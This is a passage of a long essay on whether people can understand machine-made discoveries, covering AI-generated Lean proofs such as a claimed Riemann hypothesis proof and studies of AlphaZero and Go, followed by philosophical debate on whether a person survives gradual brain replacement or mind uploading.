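The plan of Appel and Haken's proof is short. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that any map containing a listed arrangement can be shrunk there, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map has a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements.

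The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed the idea of proof. Earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole argument and confirm it, but nobody could do that with this one. In Tymoczko's view, mathematicians believed the theorem partly because of an experiment, running a computer program. Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof.

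Teller's reply is convincing about knowledge. A proof that people can read and check may still be wrong, and Alfred Kempe's readable proof of the same theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. But the reply leaves open whether the computer's proof lets anyone understand the theorem. A reader can understand the plan and why it would work, but doesn't learn why four colours suffice, beyond the fact that each arrangement turned out to be harmless. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the list of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check in full. Their work made the theorem more certain but didn't supply a single reason that covers all the cases.

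### Lessons from chess and Go

Games make it easier to measure what people have learned, because a player who has grasped an idea should find better moves. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) using AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

Researchers looked for patterns in the chess program AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its preferred line of play from worse ones, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from example positions and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new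 positions than on the first set, by roughly 6 to 42 percentage points.

Because the later positions were new, the grandmasters could not have solved them just by remembering AlphaZero's moves. This is some evidence of understanding, as when a pupil who has followed one proof can adapt it to other numbers. But the evidence is thin. Each grandmaster saw only a dozen or so positions at each stage, so the smallest gain may be a single extra solution, and no comparison group practised without the lessons. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues had discarded the concepts that the weaker program could not learn. Their experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of what is new in AlphaZero, but it does not measure how much they can't.

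For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues collected more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The quality of play changed little for decades and then rose clearly after 2016, the year the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became more common, and more of them were good.

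The study shows that people played better after the machines arrived, on a scale large enough to rule out luck, but it can't show that they understood why their moves were better. The measure rewards moves a program rates highly, so a professional who memorised a program's openings at home would score well. New moves don't rule out copying either, because the first player to copy a machine's surprising move in a tournament also plays something new.

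### Machine proofs that people have reworked

In mathematics, people can not only choose the right move but also give reasons for a result, which others can test. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, often with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use again. Mathematicians want both. The two used to come together, because no mathematician could have written an enormous logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it. An AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. Even when both are published together, they may not match. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed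 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's September result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it.

People have understood some machine discoveries well. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes a new method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, which earlier methods had achieved only by making random choices. Doing this without random choices had been an open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife had spent about two years on it. In their paper on the method, Khanna, Putterman and Song write that AI generated all the main ideas and that they verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

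Simplifying an argument is better evidence of understanding than a chess score, because it requires knowing which parts are essential. Here people who had not found an idea came to understand it well enough to improve its presentation, as one would expect on the enhancement reading.

Mathematicians can also digest a result through conversation. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove that solutions of several fluid equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In a post of 8 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the two had spent weeks reworking the arguments and that Buckmaster had explained the key ideas to him by phone. Tao could then summarize the strategy in a few lines. It is to repeatedly add small, rapid ripples to a flow, so that the slower motion amplifies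 each ripple until the ripple dominates.

By 20 November there were three new results, which Tao (2026) ranked by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The most digested was a human-readable proof that an ideal fluid can break down without any outside force. The same result for fluids with internal friction came second, because its strategy was broadly clear but the proof still had to be written up properly, and the Riemann hypothesis came last.

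### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture of Leslie Valiant's from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids both formulas have a huge number of terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n grid eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

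Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n, because n^k = exp(k log n). They are still far below the number of operations the best known method takes, which is about 2ⁿ.

A day later Aaronson described the arguments from "what little I understand so far". Both papers seemed to compress the computation in some difficult way and then use diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He could explain why this should avoid one well-known obstacle to such proofs, but not yet how the arguments avoid another.

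So an expert had an outline within a day. That is much less than understanding why the proofs work, but it suggests that they are layered, so a reader can start with the main argument and read the details where necessary. Both companies also helped by releasing papers along with the code.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. On 20 November Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. No paper accompanied it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called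 the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

People knew almost at once that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several separately written programs checked the steps.

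These precautions guarded against bugs like the one the security firm Trail of Bits had described in September in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which let Lean accept a bogus proof of a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability, and this was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Tymoczko would still say that belief in the theorem depends on running computers. But mathematicians now have proofs about some of the programs they rely on, which is a better basis for trust than Appel and Haken could offer.

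The verification did not explain the proof. On 22 November, KIberblick's German report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) stated that nobody had yet understood the proof. Two days later, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it was too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas mathematicians could use elsewhere. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

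Just knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is still very useful. As Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of these now hold without the "if". People can understand how each result follows from the hypothesis while taking the hypothesis itself on trust.

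De Toffoli and Duede see that trust as the problem in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof is special because in principle a person can check it alone instead of relying on someone else's word. They conclude that mathematicians may need a new ideal of proof that includes being intelligible and shareable. Whether to call arguments that rest on trust "proofs" is a matter of choice, but either way people know that the hypothesis is true and do not yet know why.

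A person who spent one minute on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 99 years to read the code. Reading it would therefore take more than a human lifetime, which makes it incomprehensible in the practical sense that the arguments about universal computers did not rule out. But we can't infer much about the length of the shortest good explanation from the length of the code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits. Andrew Wiles's original proof, with a supporting paper he wrote with Richard Taylor, takes about 130 pages, and specialists understand it well. It is that short because it relies on a large body of earlier work, which the Lean version has to spell out.

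Much of Alpöge's code may likewise restate mathematics that people already understand. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that the code directly uses only Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so it must contain everything else the proof needs. After a very early look, Tao reported that the code seems to draw on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry.

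In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao had said that people prize problems like this one because a solution would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A less hopeful possibility is that Claude reached the result through an immense combination of known techniques, in which case there may be no central idea to extract. The proof would then resemble Appel and Haken's, with millions of steps that work for no common reason.

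Human proofs can be hard to understand too. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, AI models helped readers find problems in the draft, which they reported within about eight hours.

### Solving as a proxy for understanding

Mathematicians had begun to argue about this before the Riemann proof. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration on 11 September, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but complain that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, conceptual understanding.

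Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for finding a new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. A machine may solve such a problem without anyone gaining an insight. The medallists fear that producing ever more "true/false" statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground", and that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

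A week earlier, Tao (2026) had used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. The problem asks whether the equations for fluids with friction can break down. Solving it would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know how well their simulations work. Its value lies in what people would learn while solving it. Tao worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, and OpenAI announced its solution five days later.

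*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) opens with a childhood memory that gives some reason to doubt that an existing solution stops people from learning by working on a problem. At about eleven, Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes and not knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled that case two centuries before. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the first differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the second are 12, 18 and 24, and the third are 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, equal to 1 × 2 × … × n. He learned this from a failed attempt at a case that was already solved, so an existing solution need not prevent such learning, though it does remove much of the professional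 reward for trying.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, covers thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. Nguyen adds that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury".

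Nguyen is right about how mathematicians work. But if people build on more and more theorems that nobody has understood, they will know more while understanding a smaller part of what they know. This would expand the mathematical toolkit, as Nguyen says, but it would also be a step towards the dependence on greater minds that the discontinuity reading predicts.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, accepts the distinction between results and understanding but finds it odd for mathematicians to use it against machines when universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they publish. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there. This seems to be the most important point in the exchange, because a system that could also explain its proofs would remove much of the medallists' worry.

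### Understanding the machine itself

A person can understand a discovery without understanding the mind that made it, just as a student can follow Euclid's proofs without knowing anything about his brain. Understanding an AI system is a separate task, and a harder one than the work on AlphaZero might suggest, because Schut and colleagues extracted a few concepts from a program that only played board games.

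Engineers can inspect every number inside a large AI model, but they lack an accurate description that is short enough to grasp. Such a description would be the kind of theory that Nielsen hoped for.

### Delay or break

Difficult mathematics has often looked impenetrable at first. In *The Future of Mathematics*, the logician Avigad (2026) describes a lecture on the foundations of geometry that Riemann gave as a young man and that appeared in print in 1868. Felix Klein, a student at about that time, remembered that much of it seemed "dark and difficult to understand". Mathematicians later rebuilt the subject around the lecture, and those who had absorbed its ideas from the beginning of their training admired its clarity.

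Judging by this precedent, it is much too early to call the Riemann proof a break in understanding. But Riemann's lecture packed new concepts into a few pages, so each hour of study taught the reader a lot. Machine proofs may instead spread few new concepts over many pages. Avigad wrote in early October that AI systems had reached all their solutions so far by combining techniques that people already had. The systems were superhuman in the number of combinations they could try.

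This counts against the idea that machines already think in concepts people could never form. But the cases of 2026 are weak evidence about future minds of a different quality. Systems that surpass people mainly in speed, memory and persistence are close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and nobody expected a weakly superhuman mind to have incomprehensible ideas.

These discoveries show more about the pace of discovery. The day after the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent governing the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices is exactly 9/4. Many experts had been confident that it was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the Riemann proof, five days old, "already feels like last week's news". The mathematician Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counted 372 results in 719 files that OpenAI had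 released at once in October.

Huiberts regards these files as a familiar kind of failure. In her view, whoever proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and to explain them, and a journal would send back a paper that did not. If she is right, better writing would let people understand much of what they now don't. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise had no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 papers "if and when" they understood them.

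That work takes scarce specialists weeks or months for each result, so people may never understand a large share of the new mathematics. This would be a growing backlog rather than a break in understanding, and it would shrink if AI systems became as good at explaining proofs as they are at finding them. The Riemann proof is the obvious test. If someone turns it into a book that a graduate student can follow, with or without a machine's help, understanding will only have been delayed, as in the case Klein remembered. If mathematicians and much better systems all keep failing to shorten it, it will be the best example yet of an important truth whose explanation is too long for a person to follow in a lifetime.

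## Whether a person survives gradual replacement or uploading

People who cannot follow a greater mind's reasoning might one day acquire better brains that can, but this would help them only if they still existed afterwards. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology, yet he has puzzled in print for more than twenty years over whether anyone would survive the merger.

### Kurzweil's puzzle

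Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, set out the problem in a few paragraphs. His reasoning has seven steps:

1. A scanner could copy Kurzweil's pattern while he slept. The copy would not be him, because he would still be in bed and might not even know about it.
2. If the copy is not him while he is alive, it does not become him when someone destroys the original. Copying followed by destruction is therefore the end of him.
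3. Gradually replacing his parts would leave the same thing behind, a new system with his pattern and no old Kurzweil.
4. If two procedures leave the same thing behind, he survives both or neither.
5. So gradual replacement is also the end of him.
6. His body gradually replaces its own matter all the time.
7. So he is constantly coming to an end, and someone very like him keeps taking his place.

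Hardly anyone can believe step 7, so something earlier must be wrong. Step 6 is roughly right. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the proteins that power synapses last about an hour, and that neurons replace all their molecules within a month. "All" is too strong, since the DNA in most neurons of the cortex is as old as the person. But few people would think their survival depends on keeping those atoms.

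Step 4 is more doubtful. Kurzweil calls the two procedures "entirely equivalent" without arguing for it. A thing's identity can depend on its history as well as its present state. A forged banknote might match a genuine one atom for atom, but only the genuine one came from the mint. Similarly, two procedures could produce indistinguishable people, only one of whom had existed from the start.

Kurzweil's 2005 book repeats the puzzle at greater length but does not solve it. He writes that "despite these dilemmas" he remains a patternist, someone who sees a person as a pattern that persists in time. Kurzweil (2012), in *This is your brain on neural implants*, comes closer to an answer. He says that a scanned copy, "You 2", would be conscious but a different person, while if surgeons replaced a person's brain region by region, that person would still exist. He admits that the two procedures have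 equivalent results, but says that people persist as a pattern with "stability and continuity".

Continuity could explain why a person survives gradual replacement but not copying, since only gradual replacement has it. But if survival requires continuity, having the right pattern is not enough.

Kurzweil did not stay with this answer. In 2023 he republished the older version, still unsolved, as *Who am I + What am I*. In his 2024 book, he suggests that people may one day transfer their memories and personalities to a digital medium. According to the Cato Institute's review, he also treats consciousness as a fundamental force that complex information processing "awakens". If he is right, a digital replica could be conscious. But the man asleep in bed would be too, so this doesn't settle which of them is Kurzweil.

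### A pattern in two places

According to patternism, a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change every millisecond, but the shape can last for years.

The main difficulty for patternism is that a pattern can be in two places at once, but two copies of a mind cannot both be numerically identical with the original. Suppose a clinic scans Ann, destroys her body and builds two copies, one in Perth and one in Oslo. Patternism implies that both are Ann, yet one could be awake while the other is asleep, and one could die while the other lives on.

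Kurzweil's stream analogy has the same problem. If someone arranged identical rocks in another river, the water there would take the same shape, but it would be a second eddy. The eddy that lasts for years is a continuous process in one place, in which the flow at each moment shapes the flow at the next.

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, object to the related idea that a mind is a program. A program is abstract, like an equation, so it has no location and causes nothing, whereas people act in the world and live through time. A patternist can reply that a person is a particular running of the program, which is a concrete event in a machine. But two machines can run the same program as two separate runnings, so the patternist then has to say what makes a later running the continuation of an earlier one. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload*, likewise thinks the real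 problem with uploading is how to tell minds apart and count them if they are only formal patterns.

Some advocates of uploading accept that a person can have several successors. Keith Wiley, who favours this "branching identity", proposes in Carboncopies' *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that a person's identity lies in the memories they have at a given moment. On this view, they do not need an unbroken stream of consciousness linking them to their past. If uploading produced two copies of a woman named Ann, both would have an equal claim to her history, but they would still be two women. One could preserve strict identity by saying, as the philosopher David Lewis did about such cases, that two people had shared Ann's body all along. Otherwise, "identity" here means a looser relation.

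### Whether anyone would be there

On most views, a person can survive as a machine only if the machine is conscious. A computer that talked exactly like Ann but felt nothing would give her no experiences to look forward to. The main exception is the view that people are organisms, since an organism can go on living in a permanent coma.

Chalmers argues that an upload would be conscious if it reproduced the brain's organisation accurately enough. He assumes a computer can imitate everything relevant that neurons do, and imagines surgeons swapping a brain's parts one by one for circuits that behave just like the tissue they replace. During the process, consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade, or remain.

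If consciousness vanished suddenly when surgeons replaced one component of the brain, they could divide that component into ten smaller ones and replace those in turn. Repeating this would show either that consciousness fades gradually or that replacing a single neuron, or something smaller, can turn off a whole mind. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded, someone might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset, because the replacement circuits would keep their behaviour unchanged. They would be deeply out of touch with their own experience. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most probably remain.

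People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, even though they walk into furniture. In the case Chalmers describes, no behaviour would reveal such a mistake. His argument makes continued consciousness the most reasonable assumption, but nobody could confirm it by watching or questioning the patient.

Schneider's "chip test" faces the same limit. Surgeons would replace brain tissue involved in consciousness with a chip, and researchers would check whether the patient lost any experience. If the patient reported a loss, that would be good evidence that the chip could not support consciousness. But a report of no change would be weaker evidence that it could, because a chip that perfectly imitated the tissue would lead to the same report either way.

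Even a conscious upload might be only a close likeness of the original person. Chalmers points out that he would still be dead if someone killed him but spared his molecule-for-molecule twin.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers's case for surviving gradual replacement concerns an imaginary man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same work. After 100 months, none of the biological brain remains. The argument has two premises:

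- After each month's operation, the patient is the same person as he was before it.
- If he is the same person after every operation, he is still Dave after the hundredth.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that some operation kills Dave, although he notices nothing and behaves as before. Surgeons could also replace as little as one neuron at a time. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, the everyday death of neurons might be killing people without their knowing it.

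Arguments of this form can fail. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing every grain leaves no heap. Dave's survival might similarly diminish with each operation. If each one preserved 99 per cent of his survival and the losses compounded, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 operations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone. He concludes that people could survive gradual uploading at least as much as they ordinarily survive over many years.

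Chalmers also argues from the continuity of experience. Suppose Dave stays awake while surgeons replace his neurons over several hours. No replacement interrupts his consciousness, so one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end. Chalmers regards this as an extremely strong reason to think the same person is there throughout, especially if memory and character also continue.

Dave's circuits only imitate his neurons, whereas the enhancement reading requires new abilities. Chalmers thinks that someone could also survive a complete overhaul of their mental design if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. This claim goes beyond the argument from Dave, which relies on replacements that leave his mental life unchanged.

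### A copy beside the original

Chalmers's argument against surviving an upload starts with a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body, and it seems natural that he should also keep Dave's house and friends, so DigiDave seems to be someone else. It is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could then turn DigiDave into Dave, so Dave dies if the scan destroys his brain.

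One reply is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. BioDave has the better claim to be Dave, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave does not exist. But then whether DigiDave is Dave could depend on whether a technician in another building destroyed the original brain. Many people find it hard to believe that survival could depend on something so external.

The optimist could also insist that DigiDave is Dave in both cases. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to being Dave, so the two would have to be the same person, even though they soon have different thoughts. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to treat the case as fission, in which Dave survives as both men without being numerically identical to either.

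These arguments are compatible so far, since Dave could survive 100 months of replacement and still not survive a scan that destroyed his brain. They conflict when Chalmers speeds up the replacement. If Dave can survive it over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it is hard to see why replacing everything at once should be different in principle. But instant replacement looks very much like destroying a brain and starting up a copy, which the case of BioDave and DigiDave suggested was death.

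The arguments reach different conclusions because the gradual case follows one person through a series of changes, with no one else who could be that person. The copying case starts with a completed copy, while the original still exists and has a better claim to be that person. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, and would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological existence. He leans towards thinking that people would also survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it.

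### Whether speed can matter

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to trust gradual replacement but fear scan-and-copy. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a brain would take about 1,000 days. If a person survives that but not instant replacement, then either a tiny increase in speed is enough to kill them at some point, or their survival gradually diminishes as the speed rises. Wiley and Koene find both ideas implausible, and they make the same argument about distance. A silicon neuron sits a few thousandths of a millimetre from the cell it replaces, while a copied brain might be light years from the original, but they regard this as only a difference of degree.

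Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), points out that people already distinguish between gradual and instant replacement for ordinary objects. A tree can replace all its cells over many years and remain the same tree, but if something instantly destroyed and replaced every cell, the result would be a new tree.

His explanation is that a lasting object causes its own later states, a process philosophers call immanent causation. When surgeons replace a few neurons, the rest of the brain still causes most of what the brain does next. The new parts join in this activity and in time become established. If surgeons replace everything at once, no established part remains to cause the brain's later states.

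Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 parts are established once the process is under way. That number falls to 85 if five parts change per unit of time, and to 70 if ten do. Speed matters in this model only because it affects how much of the object's past shapes its future.

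The model answers Kurzweil's step 4 because two procedures with the same result can differ in whether one brain continued throughout. It does not specify how long a silicon neuron would take to become part of a brain. If a neuron only had to pass on a few signals to become part of it, replacing the whole brain in an hour might be safe.

Weber also needs the premise that people survive only if the hardware of their minds continues. This supports his case against copying better than his case for gradual replacement, because it makes continuing hardware necessary for survival but not sufficient. He accepts that there may be borderline speeds of replacement at which it is indeterminate whether the person survives. He thinks such indeterminacy seems impossible because people imagine their own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline experience.

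### Doubts about merging

Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi doubt that people could survive either kind of uploading. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers reports their objection that an uploaded person might be in Australia one moment and in the United States the next, without passing through the places between. They argue that objects do not move like that. Chalmers answers that a university can move by decree and a database can jump from one computer to another.

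His examples refute a general rule about objects, but a university's location depends partly on people's agreement, unlike a dog's. Corabi and Schneider could therefore keep a narrower rule for things whose existence does not depend on convention, but they would need to show that people are more like dogs than like databases.

They also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, engineers could gradually upload one person to two places and create two continuations of the stream. Chalmers replies that the new parts must work with the remaining brain throughout, so a backup that merely recorded the brain's activity would not be part of the person. If both sets of parts controlled the brain together, they would form one system. Engineers might later separate them, but that would be fission, which can also happen without uploading if someone divides a brain. His reply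 shows that gradual uploading adds no new problem, but it leaves the problem of fission unsolved.

Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, that sells "Merge", a package that transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the customer is essentially a biological brain, Merge will kill them at some point. If the customer is a soul, they need some reason to think the soul will stay with the new hardware. If the customer survives by inheriting memories, beliefs and character, they might survive Merge, but a drastic enough change to these traits could also end their existence.

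Some philosophers add that a person needs a life story that connects their memories. Turner and Schneider suggest that a chip might preserve such a story or even help write it. They are unsure whether that would strengthen the self or turn an autobiography into a biography.

They recommend "metaphysical humility", which means not staking one's life on a disputed theory of the self. They want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute to customers, much as genetic counsellors explain tests to patients. They also advise people who suspect that they are their brains to add devices to intact brain tissue rather than replace it. People can follow this advice without knowing which theory is right, because nearly all of the theories imply that a modest addition to a working brain is safe. Kurzweil's plan to connect the neocortex to the cloud could meet this condition as long as the biological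 brain kept working, but whether the person would survive a very large expansion is a separate question.

### People as organisms

The philosophers Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon defend the biological view, on which a person is a human animal and survives as long as that animal is alive. Olson's best-known argument starts with the animal sitting in the reader's chair. It has the reader's brain, so it presumably thinks the reader's thoughts. If the reader were something other than the animal, two thinkers would be sitting in the chair. It is simpler to suppose the reader is the animal.

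Scanning a person and destroying their body would then kill them, however good the copy. According to Weber, the standard version of the view does not treat the brain as essential to the organism. Dave could then survive the gradual replacement of his brain much as people survive a hip replacement, provided that the rest of his body stayed alive. But if the silicon brain moved to a robot and the body died, Dave would die too, even if his stream of thought never paused.

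Many people find that conclusion hard to accept. Weber asks the reader to imagine surgeons removing everything except a working brain. If the person's thoughts and feelings continued, the person would seem to have outlived the animal. Some defenders of the biological view reply that the organism would survive as a brain, because the brain sustains the capacities most typical of its kind. If they are right, the brain is again essential to survival, and replacing it is more dangerous.

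### Parfit and what matters in survival

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced Chalmers, denied that the question of survival must always have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Someone who knew everything about the meetings and members could still ask whether it was the same club, but would have nothing left to discover. Parfit thought questions about personal identity could be like this. On his view, once someone has described Dave's brain, body and mental life after fifty operations, there may be no further fact about whether he is still Dave.

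Parfit also argued that identity is not what matters. Suppose surgeons divide a brain and put each half in a new body, and both patients wake with the original person's memories and character. They are two people, so the original cannot be identical to both, and there is no reason to identify the original with one rather than the other. But if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say the patient had lived. It would be strange if the other half's survival made the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connectedness and continuity, which can hold between one person and two successors.

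Parfit did not discuss uploading, but his view makes it far less frightening. He thought that psychological links matter whatever causes them, so a scanner could preserve them just as well as a living brain does. DigiDave could then give Dave nearly everything worth wanting in survival, even if DigiDave is not Dave.

Kurzweil's sleeper is a hard case for this view. If he woke to hear that a copy of him was doing well and that his old body was no longer needed, he would probably still feel that he had something to lose. A defender of Parfit can say that this fear comes from a false belief in a deeper self, but the belief is hard to give up.

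In his 2012 reply, Chalmers suspects that there are no deep facts about who survives as whom. People care about memory and continuity largely because they take them as signs of such facts, and without the facts "these reasons seem to have little residual force". He leans towards thinking that people have no special reason to care about their own future, although he finds it impossible to stop caring. If he is right, uploading is as good as ordinary survival only because ordinary survival offers less than people thought.

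Buben (2017) explains in *Personal Immortality in Transhumanism and Ancient Indian Philosophy* that early Buddhists reached a related view. They saw the self as a passing collection of thoughts, memories and bodily states. They advised giving up the attachment that makes people want to preserve the self, rather than looking for a more durable way to preserve it.

These theories support very different versions of the enhancement reading. The table assumes that silicon can support consciousness.

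| What a person is | Gradual replacement of the brain | Destructive copying | What the enhancement reading can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern of information | The person survives. | The person survives, but a second copy has an equal claim. | People could become software, if patternists can solve the problem of duplicates. |
| A mind that depends on continuing hardware | The person can survive if the process is slow enough. | The person dies. | People could become machines by degrees, but could not send themselves to one. |
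| A living organism | On the standard version, the person survives while the body lives. | The person dies. | People could gain superhuman abilities, but could not outlive their bodies. |
| A biological brain | The person dies at some point. | The person dies. | Devices could enhance people only by adding to a working brain. |
| A soul | It depends on whether the soul stays. | It depends on whether the soul moves. | Nobody could observe whether the enhanced being was the same person. |
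| A series of psychological links, with no deeper fact | Most of what matters continues. | Most of what matters continues. | Enhancement could give people what they want from survival, even without identity. |

### Choosing without an answer

Philosophers have not settled on any of these theories. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, and 38 per cent leaned towards the view that the traveller survives and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies. When the organisers asked directly about uploading in 2020, about twice as many chose death as survival.

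Trying the procedure would not settle the question either. An upload would remember agreeing to it and then waking up, so it would report success whether it was the original person or a new one. Chalmers expects gradual uploading to convince most people once their friends and relatives have gone through it and seem unchanged. He may be right about what people will believe, but the friends would say the same things whichever theory in the table is correct.

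The risk of uploading also depends on the alternative. If uploading turned out to be death, someone with a week to live would lose a week, while a healthy thirty-year-old might lose fifty years. The thirty-year-old could perhaps gain many of the same abilities from devices that left the brain intact.

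## Selves that grow, merge or are copied

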